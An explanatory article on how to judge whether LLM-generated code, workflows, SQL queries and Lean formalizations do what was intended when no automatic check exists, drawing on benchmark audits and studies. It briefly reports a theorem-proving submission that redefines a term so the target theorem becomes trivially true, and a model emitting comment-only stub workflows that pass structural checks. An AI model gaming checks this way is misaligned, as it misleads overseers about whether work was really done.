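# Judging whether LLM-generated code does what was intended when no automatic check exists

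## What does it mean for generated code to have no oracle?

Large language models (LLMs) write programs from requests in ordinary language, and someone then has to find out whether the program does the right thing. Software testers call any source of that answer an oracle. An oracle can be a test that compares an output with an expected value, an older program that people already trust, a specification precise enough for a machine to apply, or a person who knows what the output ought to be. When people say generated code has no oracle, they usually mean that the only oracle is a person.

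*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "oracle" to William Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In the early 1980s Elaine Weyuker examined an assumption behind most work on testing, that the tester can always tell a right output from a wrong one. She called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if working out the correct output is possible in principle but too hard in practice. A typical example is a simulation written because nobody knows the answer. One workaround is what Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately for the same job. If the two outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, though both programs could share a mistake and still agree.

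Barr and colleagues give the name "oracle problem" to the difficulty of telling desired behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that they collected, only 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle at all. They also define what a perfect oracle would have to do. Let *a* be a record of what went into a program and what came out. An oracle D maps *a* to true or false, though for some records it may give no answer. The ground truth G is an imaginary oracle that always answers and is always right. Then:

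- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), so that it accepts only correct behaviour.
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so that it accepts all correct behaviour.

Real oracles lead to two kinds of mistake, which Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls misses and false alarms. A miss is a wrong program that the tester passes, and a false alarm is a right program that the tester fails. Many oracles, including any finite set of tests, are also partial, meaning that they check only some of the intended behaviour.

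### What a request leaves unsaid

The only statement of intent that usually comes with generated code is the request itself, and ordinary language is a poor specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another wants [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. A typical LLM writes the program the first user wants. Whether that program is correct depends on which user asked, and the request is the same for both. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap".

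Ambiguous task descriptions are common even in benchmarks, whose tasks are written to be graded. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites research on SpecFix, a tool that repairs ambiguous task descriptions, which found actionable ambiguity in 43.58% of benchmark descriptions.

Sometimes a description of what code should do contains a word that seems clear but has more than one plausible meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) studies the translation of English statements about Java code into assertions that a computer can check. One statement says that an element inserted into a list at a valid index ends up at that index. The position just past the end of the list is valid for insertion, although no element is there yet. One candidate translation missed this case because it required the index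 to be less than the list's length. The English statement doesn't contain the information needed to settle such differences, so someone has to supply it. When two plausible translations remain, the tool finds a concrete situation on which they disagree and asks the programmer about it. In the experiments, a program that knew the right answer took the programmer's place.

### A five-step workflow

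Even simple office automation can lack an oracle. A storage snapshot is a saved copy of a disk, and companies that rent computers from Amazon's EC2 service accumulate thousands of them. Suppose an administrator asks an LLM for a five-step workflow: list our storage snapshots, narrow the list to those older than 30 days, exclude those tagged "keep", delete the rest, and email me a report. Such requests are routine. In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026) tested IBM's workflow generator on 29 prompts based on real users' requests, including EC2 snapshot management.

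Here is one possible answer, in Python:

```python
import boto3
from datetime import datetime, timedelta, timezone

def clean_up(address):
    ec2, mail = boto3.client("ec2"), boto3.client("ses")
    cutoff = datetime.now(timezone.utc) - timedelta(days=30)

    # 1. list storage snapshots
    snapshots = ec2.describe_snapshots(OwnerIds=["self"])["Snapshots"]
    # 2. narrow to those older than 30 days
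    old = [s for s in snapshots if s["StartTime"] < cutoff]
    # 3. exclude those tagged "keep"
    rest = [s for s in old
            if not any(t["Key"] == "keep" for t in s.get("Tags", []))]
    # 4. delete the rest
    for s in rest:
        ec2.delete_snapshot(SnapshotId=s["SnapshotId"])
    # 5. email a report
    mail.send_email(
        Source=address, Destination={"ToAddresses": [address]},
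        Message={"Subject": {"Data": "Snapshot clean-up"},
                 "Body": {"Text": {"Data": f"Deleted {len(rest)}"}}})
```

The code is valid and runs. But some of the administrator's colleagues type their tags by hand and write "Keep". According to AWS's *Tag your Amazon EC2 resources*, tags are case-sensitive, and EC2 treats them as strings with no meaning. A snapshot tagged "Keep" therefore fails the comparison in step 3, stays on the list, and is deleted in step 4.

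No later step catches the error. EC2 deletes snapshots by identifier, not by tag, so only step 3 protects the tagged ones. Deleting a snapshot also deletes its tags, which were the best evidence that anyone had meant to protect it. The emailed report gives only a count, which doesn't reveal the error.

The program is wrong here, even though it arguably did exactly what was requested, because the administrator meant to protect every snapshot that a colleague had marked, however the colleague spelled "keep". That fact is in neither the request nor the code. The same program would be correct for the same request in an office where everybody types "keep" in lower case. The request is ambiguous in other ways too. An EC2 tag consists of a key and an optional value, so "tagged keep" could refer to a key called "keep" or to a key called "retention" whose value is "keep". It is also unclear whether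 a snapshot with the key "keep" and the value "no" should be protected.

### What a machine can settle

Generated code can pass a series of checks, each asking for more than the one before.

| Check | Can a machine settle it? | The snapshot program |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | Yes, from the grammar of the language | Passes |
| It satisfies the format or type checker | Yes, from a schema or a set of type rules | Passes |
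| It runs | Yes, for the inputs and surroundings tried | Passes |
| It passes the available tests | Yes, if there are any | Passes, if every "keep" tag in the tests is in lower case |
| It does what the requester intended | Only if someone has written the whole intention down in a form a machine can check | Fails |

Parsing and format checking together establish syntactic validity, often called structural validity in work on workflows. IBM's structural check, as Wrenn and colleagues describe it, requires a workflow to conform to the platform's schema, refer only to building blocks that exist, give them inputs and outputs of the right types, wire its variables properly and display correctly on screen. A workflow can meet all these requirements and still use the wrong building blocks. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) likewise say that validating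 the data LLMs pass to business software can reject a malformed value, but cannot establish that a well-formed one is true or that the procedure that produced it was right.

Running code reveals faults that checking its form cannot. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) deals with files that describe the servers and networks a cloud provider should set up. A file that names an outdated machine image has valid syntax and passes the style and rule checker, but fails when the provider tries to build it. How many of these checks a machine can run also depends on the language and the tools available. *MuninAI* (2026), an assistant for research groups, executes the Python it generates, compiles its C++, and only parses and lints its R (a linter scans code for suspicious patterns without running it). It labels each result "executed", "compiled" or "linted", because a user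 might otherwise assume that R code that never ran was as well tested as the Python.

Even the claim that a program runs applies only to particular occasions. A machine can confirm that the snapshot program runs today on this account, but no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish.

Tests come closer to the requester's purpose, but running them shows only whether the program agrees with the tests. The tests may be few or wrong, and people do find errors when they read code that has passed them. A mathematical proof covers every input instead of a handful, but it shows only that the code matches a formal specification, and someone has to get that specification right. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for the task of finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both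 lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", even though a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

The last check is for semantic correctness, which means that the program does what the requester intended on all the inputs it is meant to handle. A large share of code can pass the earlier checks and fail this one, but how large has to be measured.

### Where the last check has no automatic form

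Some software has a good oracle. For example, you can test a new sorting routine by comparing its output with an old one's on a million random lists. Four kinds of generated code rarely have anything comparable.

One-off scripts lack an oracle because writing a careful test suite takes longer than writing the script, and a user who cannot program cannot write the tests at all. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) starts from this situation, in which there is a natural-language description and a single program but no test cases, examples or feedback from the user. An LLM could write the missing tests, but Tambon and Papadakis warn that such tests are prone to error, especially when the code they accompany is wrong, and a wrong test can then approve a wrong program.

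Workflows that act on live systems pose a different problem, because trying them out does the damage. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) presents a tool for shell scripts, the short programs that people use to move, rename and delete files. Each time the user saves a change, the tool reruns the script on a simulated copy of the file system and shows what each command did. In the paper's demonstration, a script meant to sort photographs into folders by year instead renames the photographs after the years, and the user sees this before any real file has moved. The simulation covers only files, not network traffic, other running programs or attached devices, so it would not cover the snapshot workflow, which does all its harm over the network. An engineer could build a mock EC2 account with invented snapshots, but it would expose the fault only if the engineer thought to include one tagged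 "Keep". With either simulation, a person still has to judge whether the resulting behaviour is what was intended.

Little-used languages often lack tools for checking code. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs on 18 domain-specific languages, which are made for one field, such as circuit design or plotting charts. These languages tend to have few public examples, several versions in use at once, and incomplete validation tools. The researchers had to build both the tasks and the checkers for four of the languages, and they rebuilt the checkers for two more. Some of the checks they count as semantic are partial oracles. The check for LaTeX, a typesetting language, looks at the document's structure.

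Languages private to one company are worse off because they have no public benchmarks. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) used two very new languages, Gleam and MoonBit, as stand-ins for them and translated existing tasks and tests into both. ChatGPT drafted the translated tests, but the researchers had to make major corrections by hand because the model was barely proficient in either language.

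Generated code most completely lacks an oracle when it translates informal requirements into formal ones, because the output is itself meant to be the specification. Much of this work uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean translations of the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." One is faithful. Another is false because, like the English sentence, it omits the condition that the set must not be empty. The third is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem. Current translation systems accept all three, and in a pilot study 19% of the translations of graduate-level statements differed in some way from the original meaning.

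*Beyond Correctness* (2026) records cruder failures from an automatic translation system. An empty file compiles, as do a file that defines a "congruent number" as "true" and a file that has a correct definition but no theorem. Each new rule against one of these failures let another through, and the paper concludes that human auditing cannot be eliminated.

Comparing generated code with a model answer is of limited use when more than one answer can be right. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collects 227 statements from four university textbooks, none of which came with a Lean version, and points out that one statement may have several faithful translations. The release flags 18 of the statements as either false in the textbook or missing context that was lost in extraction, so the informal statements are not always reliable references either.

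### Reading a sample

When there is no automatic oracle, people read the code. Barr and colleagues treat the human as the oracle of last resort, and one that takes a lot of effort to use. Nobody can read everything an LLM produces for a large organisation, so evaluators use manual sampling, reading some of the code and generalising to the rest.

A reviewer can estimate the correctness rate of a population, such as the 2,000 workflows a company's assistant generated last month, from a random sample. The reviewer draws *n* workflows at random, with equal chances of selection for all 2,000, then compares each one drawn with its request and labels it right or wrong. If *k* of the *n* are right, the estimated correctness rate for all 2,000 is *k*/*n*. With 41 right out of 50, it is 82%.

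The same method can check an oracle. Giagnorio and colleagues had the creator of Gleam review a random sample of 50 of their translated tasks, and the creator found no major problems. Zhou and colleagues audited 20 outputs for each of their languages to see whether the automatic verdict matched the intention of the task. Where they could, they chose a mix of syntax failures, semantic failures and successes. That is a sensible way to find faults in a checker, but it means the share of correct programs among the 20 does not estimate the share in the whole set.

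An estimated rate can be wrong in two ways. The reviewer may have read too few programs, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones were sampled; another 50 workflows might have given 37 right, or 45. Or the labels may be wrong, because a person is a fallible oracle too and can miss errors or raise false alarms. For example, a reviewer who sees "keep" in both the request and the code could easily label the snapshot program right.

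## How often is a valid program the wrong program?

The snapshot program in the last section is valid but deletes snapshots that the administrator meant to keep. Researchers have measured how often valid output is wrong in automation workflows, database queries and formal mathematics. The share ranges from a few per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on the model and the task.

### IBM's workflow study

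In August 2026, Wrenn and colleagues published a test of the assistant in Concert Workflows, an IBM product that lets users automate IT work by joining ready-made action blocks. One block might list a company's servers, and another might close a port.

The IBM researchers ran each of their 29 prompts eight times on every pairing of six language models and two pipelines, for a total of 2,784 runs, or 232 per pairing. In the first pipeline, the model writes the whole workflow at once. In the second, it writes the variables, then the top-level blocks, then the blocks nested inside loops and conditions. Both pipelines check the result automatically and return any errors to the model for repair, by default at most twice.

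Writing in pieces produced many more valid workflows, and every model improved. Structural success ranged from 31.5% to 82.8% on the first pipeline and from 74.1% to 97.8% on the second.

The researchers used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an LLM judge to assess whether the valid workflows did what the prompts asked. The judge graded three valid workflows for each combination of prompt, model and pipeline. It gave each workflow a score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no verdict on whether it satisfied the prompt. The researchers counted a prompt as satisfied if at least two of the three workflows got a yes.

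| Model | Valid runs, first pipeline | Valid runs, second pipeline | Prompts satisfied, first pipeline | Prompts satisfied, second pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-4-maverick | 57.8% | 90.5% | 8 of 29 | 16 of 29 |
| mistral-medium | 39.2% | 96.1% | 8 of 29 | 13 of 29 |
| mistral-small | 33.2% | 95.7% | 5 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| llama-3-3-70b | 53.0% | 74.1% | 2 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| granite-4-h-small | 31.5% | 84.1% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
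| gpt-oss-120b | 82.8% | 97.8% | 7 of 29 | 2 of 29 |

The best model succeeded on 16 of 29 prompts (55.2%), although it produced valid workflows nine times out of ten.

On the second pipeline, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first on structure but last on meaning, satisfying 6.9% of prompts. The judge's written reasons showed that this was because the model often produced a "stub", a workflow whose only block was a comment that the required actions were unavailable. The structural check passes a stub, much as Lean compiles an empty file, because a comment is a legal block with no references to nonexistent items and no variables to wire wrongly.

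A stub would be the right answer if the actions were unavailable. But llama-4-maverick satisfied 16 of the same prompts with the same library of blocks, so the actions must have existed for many of those prompts, whether or not gpt-oss-120b's searches found them.

### How far to trust the 55.2%

All the verdicts on meaning came from the LLM judge, and nobody had yet compared them with experts' verdicts. Wrenn and colleagues list a set of expert-written workflows for that purpose as future work. The judge comes from a different company than the six models, but that doesn't show that its verdicts are right. The finding about stubs depends on the judge much less than the 55.2% does, because anyone who opens a workflow containing only one comment can see that it does nothing.

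The yes-or-no verdict is a better guide than the score to whether a workflow does what was intended, because only three of the score's ten criteria concern what the workflow does. The other seven cover conventions such as naming and password handling. The average score of granite-4-h-small rose slightly between the pipelines, from 57.3 to 58.8, while the number of prompts it satisfied fell from eight to five.

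The graded workflows are not a random sample of the valid ones. The researchers kept only valid workflows at least 40% as large as the largest valid one from the same model, prompt and pipeline, then graded the first three. The size rule was meant to remove corrupted output. But if gpt-oss-120b produced several stubs and a few full workflows for one prompt, the rule could remove the stubs, so the 6.9% may make the model look better than it is. The rule could also remove a short correct workflow because another run had produced a bloated one.

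The totals are also slightly inconsistent. The study reports 1,044 gradings, three for every combination, so each model needed 87 valid workflows on each pipeline. On the first pipeline, granite-4-h-small produced only 73 and mistral-small only 77. The judge therefore cannot have graded three different valid workflows for every prompt with these two models, and their first-pipeline results are the least reliable in the table.

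The researchers say that grading three runs let them measure the judge's stability. But the judge graded a different workflow each time, so a split verdict could mean that the judge was inconsistent or that the workflows differed in quality.

Finally, the 55.2% figure has a wide confidence interval because it comes from only 29 prompts, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. The study is good evidence that structural success can be badly misleading, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a current model gets a workflow right.

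### Two rates and their product

A workflow that the platform rejects cannot do what the user wanted. Every correct program is therefore also a valid one, and it follows that

P(correct) = P(valid) × P(correct given valid).

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 80 are valid, and 40 of those 80 are correct. Then 80% of attempts are valid and 50% of valid programs are correct. Multiplying the two gives 40%, the share of all attempts that are correct.

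A higher valid share raises the product of the valid and satisfied shares only if the satisfied share doesn't fall by a larger factor. From the first pipeline to the second, gpt-oss-120b's valid share grew by a factor of 1.18, but its satisfied share fell by a factor of 3.5. The product fell from about 20.0% to 6.7%, making the model about a third as useful even though more of its workflows were valid. The satisfied share of granite-4-h-small also fell, but its valid share grew by a factor of 2.7, so the product rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. For llama-4-maverick, both shares rose, and the product went from 15.9% to 49.9%.

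These products are rough because the identity is exact only when both factors describe the same attempts. IBM's first factor is a share of runs, but its second is a share of prompts, decided by a vote. The vote can change that second share. If each workflow for a prompt has a 40% chance of being right, at least two out of three will be right only 35% of the time.

The correct share among valid programs can fall for two reasons. First, a repair step may make broken programs valid, but many of them may still be wrong. This lowers the share, but the repair step loses no correct programs, so the product cannot fall. Second, a new method may replace correct programs with incorrect ones. If the rough products are right, this happened to gpt-oss-120b, since nothing else could make the product fall.

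The identity also shows why a rate among valid outputs is not comparable to a rate among all outputs. On IBM's first pipeline, mistral-small generated a workflow in only 83 of 232 runs, and 77 of those workflows were valid. That is 93% of the workflows it generated but 33% of its runs. The corresponding figures for gpt-oss-120b are 85% and 83%, so mistral-small ranks ahead of it on the first measure and far behind it on the second.

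*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025), an earlier study of workflow generation, shows the same effect in its comparison of models. The researchers scored generated workflows by their similarity to expected ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did equally well when they left out workflows with structural errors. But 17.3% of GPT-4o's workflows had such errors, and GPT-4o fell well behind once the researchers scored broken workflows as zero.

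Which rate to report depends on what happens to invalid programs. Wrenn and colleagues graded only valid workflows, arguing that a user would discard an invalid one and try again. For that user, the rate among valid workflows is the one that matters, and a low valid share mainly wastes time and money. A company that runs each request once, with nobody there to retry, needs that rate multiplied by the valid share.

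### Running the workflows

In *Chat2Workflow*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) went beyond checking and reading the workflows and executed them. Their benchmark has 79 instructions, grouped into 27 tasks in which a user keeps changing the request, with three test inputs per instruction. A workflow passes if it loads into Dify, a workflow platform, uses the variables named in the instruction, and is consistent with the model's plan. It resolves a test input if it runs and its output satisfies the instruction.

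All 15 models had a lower resolve rate than pass rate. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 80.17% and resolved 60.20%. GLM-4.6 had the widest average gap, passing 62.45% and resolving 35.02%.

Chat2Workflow's 60.20% resolve rate and IBM's 55.2% have different denominators. The resolve rate covers all the test inputs, including those for workflows that never ran, so the comparable IBM figure is the product, roughly 50%. The prompts, platforms and models also differ, so even this comparison provides little evidence about which assistant is better.

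In Chat2Workflow, GLM-4.6 had a higher pass rate than its successor GLM-4.7 on tasks for software developers (45.83% against 41.67%), but it resolved fewer of the test inputs (5.55% against 19.45%). There are only three developer tasks, so a single workflow could account for the difference in pass rate, but the difference in resolved inputs is harder to attribute to chance.

This benchmark also used a language model, GPT-5.1, for part of its grading, but here three volunteers checked samples of its verdicts. All three agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.18% of the sampled verdicts for passing and 93.09% of those for resolving.

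### Queries that answer a different question

A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, can run without an error and return a result that doesn't answer the user's question. *TAHOE* (2026) gives an example in which the user wants ties included, but the generated query ends with LIMIT 1, which returns a single row even when several are tied.

Automatic repair can't start without an error message. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested a system that feeds database errors back to the model. In one comparison, the feedback fixed every error except timeouts and one undefined column. It did not fix queries that ran but had the wrong meaning, such as those that confused two columns with similar names.

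*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem using two SQL experts. The study gave 508 English questions to language models trained for SQL. For each question, a model wrote 50 candidate queries, and the system returned one from the largest group of queries that gave the same result. The experts judged the 1,028 distinct queries that two of the models returned. They saw the question, the database layout and the query, but no reference answer or automatic verdict, and they had to run each query as well as read it.

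At least 99.85% of the candidates parsed. Where the experts agreed, they judged 93 of 463 queries from one model wrong and 91 of 455 from the other, about 20% in each case. Because almost every query parsed, the error rate is nearly the same for valid queries as for all queries. These counts leave out roughly a tenth of the questions, mostly because the experts disagreed or found the question too vague. The system picked the most common of 50 answers, so a user who asks for a single query may well get worse results.

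Each of these questions comes with a reference query, so an answer can be checked automatically by running both queries and comparing the results. A strict version of this check repeats the comparison on dozens of databases. The experts still judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed the strict check to be wrong, but only 36.8% and 36.3% of those that failed it.

Errors in the references are part of the explanation. One reference query looks up a student called "timmothy ward" in a database that stores the name as "Timmothy Ward", so it finds nobody. The snapshot program has the same error with "keep".

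In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the answer keys of two widely used benchmarks. An AI agent flagged suspicious examples, and SQL experts made every final decision. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 examples they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. These rates include more than wrong queries, because an example also counted as faulty if its question was ambiguous or its background notes were wrong.

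But many of the queries, which people had written, were wrong. One was meant to collect weather data around latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The annotator swapped the two numbers, so the query searches an area in Ukraine. Another counts enrolment in grades 1 to 12 using a column that also includes kindergarten.

Errors like these change how capable the systems appear. After the researchers corrected a sample of 100 BIRD examples, CHESS's measured accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh to first among the 16 systems.

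### Theorems that compile but misstate the original

*Beyond Compilation* tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on its 227 textbook statements. The agent could search Lean's mathematical library and read the compiler's error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 statements (87.2%), and two LLM judges both accepted 131 (57.7%).

Three human reviewers then read all 67 compiling translations that the judges had rejected, and a majority found a real error in 54 and no error in 13. A separate expert read a random sample of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Of the 70 that the second judge had also accepted, 67 were faithful. Applying that proportion to all 131 translations that both judges accepted gives about 125 faithful ones, and the 13 wrongly rejected ones bring the total to about 138. So about 70% of the translations that compiled were faithful, and about 61% of all the statements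 had a faithful translation.

One of the confirmed errors involves a textbook statement about a non-empty set of square matrices. If multiplying any two of them, or inverting any one, always gives a matrix in the set, then the set contains the identity matrix. The Lean version is almost word for word the same. In ordinary mathematics some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's library assigns the zero matrix as the inverse of any such matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. A reviewer has to know the library's convention to find this error, because the convention doesn't appear in the code.

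In the same study, the two factors moved in opposite directions, but the overall result improved. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With the compiler's error messages, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The share of compiling translations that the judges accepted fell from 83% to 63%, but the share of all statements with an accepted translation rose from 20% to 56%. The feedback was well worth having, although readers had more reason to doubt a translation that compiled.

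Newer models have narrowed this gap sharply. Working without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. Two newer language models reviewed the 54 rejections and found only four real errors, attributing the rest to mistakes by the judge or defects in the textbook statements. This review doesn't give an error rate for either model, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, so it reviewed its own work.

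People misstate theorems as well, and the mistakes can last for years in public collections. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean. It calls a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one a "misformalization", and reports that contributors had fixed 291 of them by May 2026. By 2 October the number of fixes had reached 511, in a collection of 3,604 statements. Dividing the two doesn't give an error rate, because one statement may need several fixes and others may have errors that nobody has fixed yet.

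Such errors matter because a proof checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in a standard test for theorem-proving systems that nobody could solve as written. Others were easier than the originals, so a system could get credit for a hard problem by solving a simple one. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes how a submission that can change a definition used in the target theorem can make the theorem trivially true and then prove it. The researchers did not count such proofs as solutions.

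Careful human review reduces these errors without eliminating them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements from papers in a leading journal that people translated into Lean and reviewed. They then ran three AI audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, checked the findings by hand, and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. Seven other statements were false as published because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

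## What do people find in code that passed its tests?

Some generated code does come with tests. In automated program repair, a system writes a fix, or patch, for a known bug. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, even if it isn't semantically correct. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a November 2026 audit of 33 studies by Wu, Feng and colleagues, points out that a patch can be plausible under one set of tests and fail a larger one.

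Tests miss faults when they check too little, which inflates a system's score. They also raise false alarms, which lower the score, when they require something the task never asked for, such as a particular function name. Adding tests to catch more faults can bring more false alarms, because an extra test can never increase the number of patches that pass from a fixed set.

Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a problem that the project's developers have since fixed. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch without seeing the tests. An automated grader then runs tests that the developers wrote. The patch must pass all of them, both those that failed on the old code and those that already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset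 of 500 tasks that engineers chose in 2024 to exclude vague descriptions and unfair tests.

These tasks come with the developers' own patch, which most generated code lacks. Researchers can use the patch as a reference to find out how much the tests missed.

### Faults the tests miss

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's tests, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. One of these changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data, and an existing function could no longer decode it.

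They then turned to differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same input and comparing the results. Their tool, PatchDiff, looks for inputs on which the generated patch and the developers' patch behave differently:

1. It finds functions that either patch changes or affects, and that the developers' own tests call directly.
2. It gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other.
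3. It runs each candidate test 20 times on both versions, and keeps the test only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Two general-purpose test generators, which Wang and colleagues tried on 133 of the patches, found no differences at all, while PatchDiff found them in 56. The full developer tests and PatchDiff mostly caught different patches:

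| | PatchDiff found a difference | PatchDiff found none |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the full developer tests | 45 | 23 |
| Passed the full developer tests | 215 | 594 |

To learn what the differences meant, one of the researchers manually examined 77 of the 260 patches, consulting the issue, the test results and the developers' patch, and discussed unclear cases with a colleague. They judged 22 patches incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed every developer test.

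One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation off, SymPy failed to create the point (1, 2), with an error that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The developers corrected the check to recognise numbers with no imaginary part, while the generated patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both versions create the point (1, 2) and pass the benchmark's tests, but the generated version also creates points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to reject. Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches, including this one, fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Six others fixed the problem for only some of the inputs the issue covered.

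### When a difference is an error

The 51 undecided patches show that a reference program is only one way of doing the job. Wu and colleagues insist that evaluators separate observing a difference from judging the patch wrong. A difference is strong evidence of an error when the program is meant to handle the input and the requirement itself specifies what should happen. Otherwise, someone should investigate it.

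The SymPy patch meets both conditions. Two of the four correct patches fail the first, because the tests that exposed a difference used illegitimate inputs, for which nobody had defined the right behaviour. In the other two, the developers' patch included a change unrelated to the issue.

The undecided cases fail the second condition. One concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library, which crashed when a user tried to save a figure object that held a reference to its on-screen canvas. The generated patch drops the reference before saving and leaves it empty after loading, whereas the developers' patch keeps the canvas accessible. The person who filed the issue asked only for the crash to stop, so either behaviour could be what they wanted. The request to remove duplicates from a list was ambiguous in the same way, but here experienced programmers had the whole project in front of them and still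 couldn't decide which behaviour was intended.

Wang and colleagues' headline estimate depends a good deal on how they treat the undecided patches. They extrapolate the rate of 22 incorrect patches in 77 to all 260, add the 23 patches that only the developer tests caught, and conclude that about 11% of plausible patches are wrong. That would inflate the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (6.2 in the paper's abstract). This calculation counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the same arithmetic would give about 31%. Neither figure includes any faults in the 594 patches that passed both checks, which nobody examined by hand.

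Comparing code with a reference can also expose mistakes in people's earlier verdicts. Wu and colleagues describe a study of Java patches in which generated tests revealed 16 differences from the reference among 257 patches that people had labelled correct. A second look showed that ten of those labels were mistaken and six of the differences were false alarms.

Wang and colleagues could use differential testing because they were auditing issues that developers had already fixed, so they had reference patches to compare against. The same method can't be used on an issue that is still open.

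A common substitute is to have a model write the tests. Wu and colleagues tried this on 449 repair tasks, checking patches first against the generated tests and then against the benchmark's withheld tests. Of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the withheld ones. After the system revised its patches in response to the generated tests, 251 passed them, of which 64 (25.5%) failed the withheld tests. The number of patches that passed both sets therefore rose by 8, while the number that passed only the generated tests rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 9 and 13.

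### Tests that reject good code

A grader that is too strict rejects correct patches. Differential testing of accepted patches cannot reveal this error, because it leaves out the rejected ones. Someone has to review the failures to check whether the task was fair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other problems.

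In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The developers happened to choose that name, but the issue doesn't mention it. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before its behaviour is tested. In a SymPy task, the developers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one.

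OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one reason for such trouble, so the 59.4% can't be taken as the error rate for all of SWE-bench Verified. But about 82 of the 138 selected tasks were flawed, which means at least 16.4% or so of the full 500 are. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI had estimated the rate at 5% to 10%, partly because three annotators had vetted every task, but that vetting evidently missed a fair number of bad tests.

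OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. A few months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in mid-2026, describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

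- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run it. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

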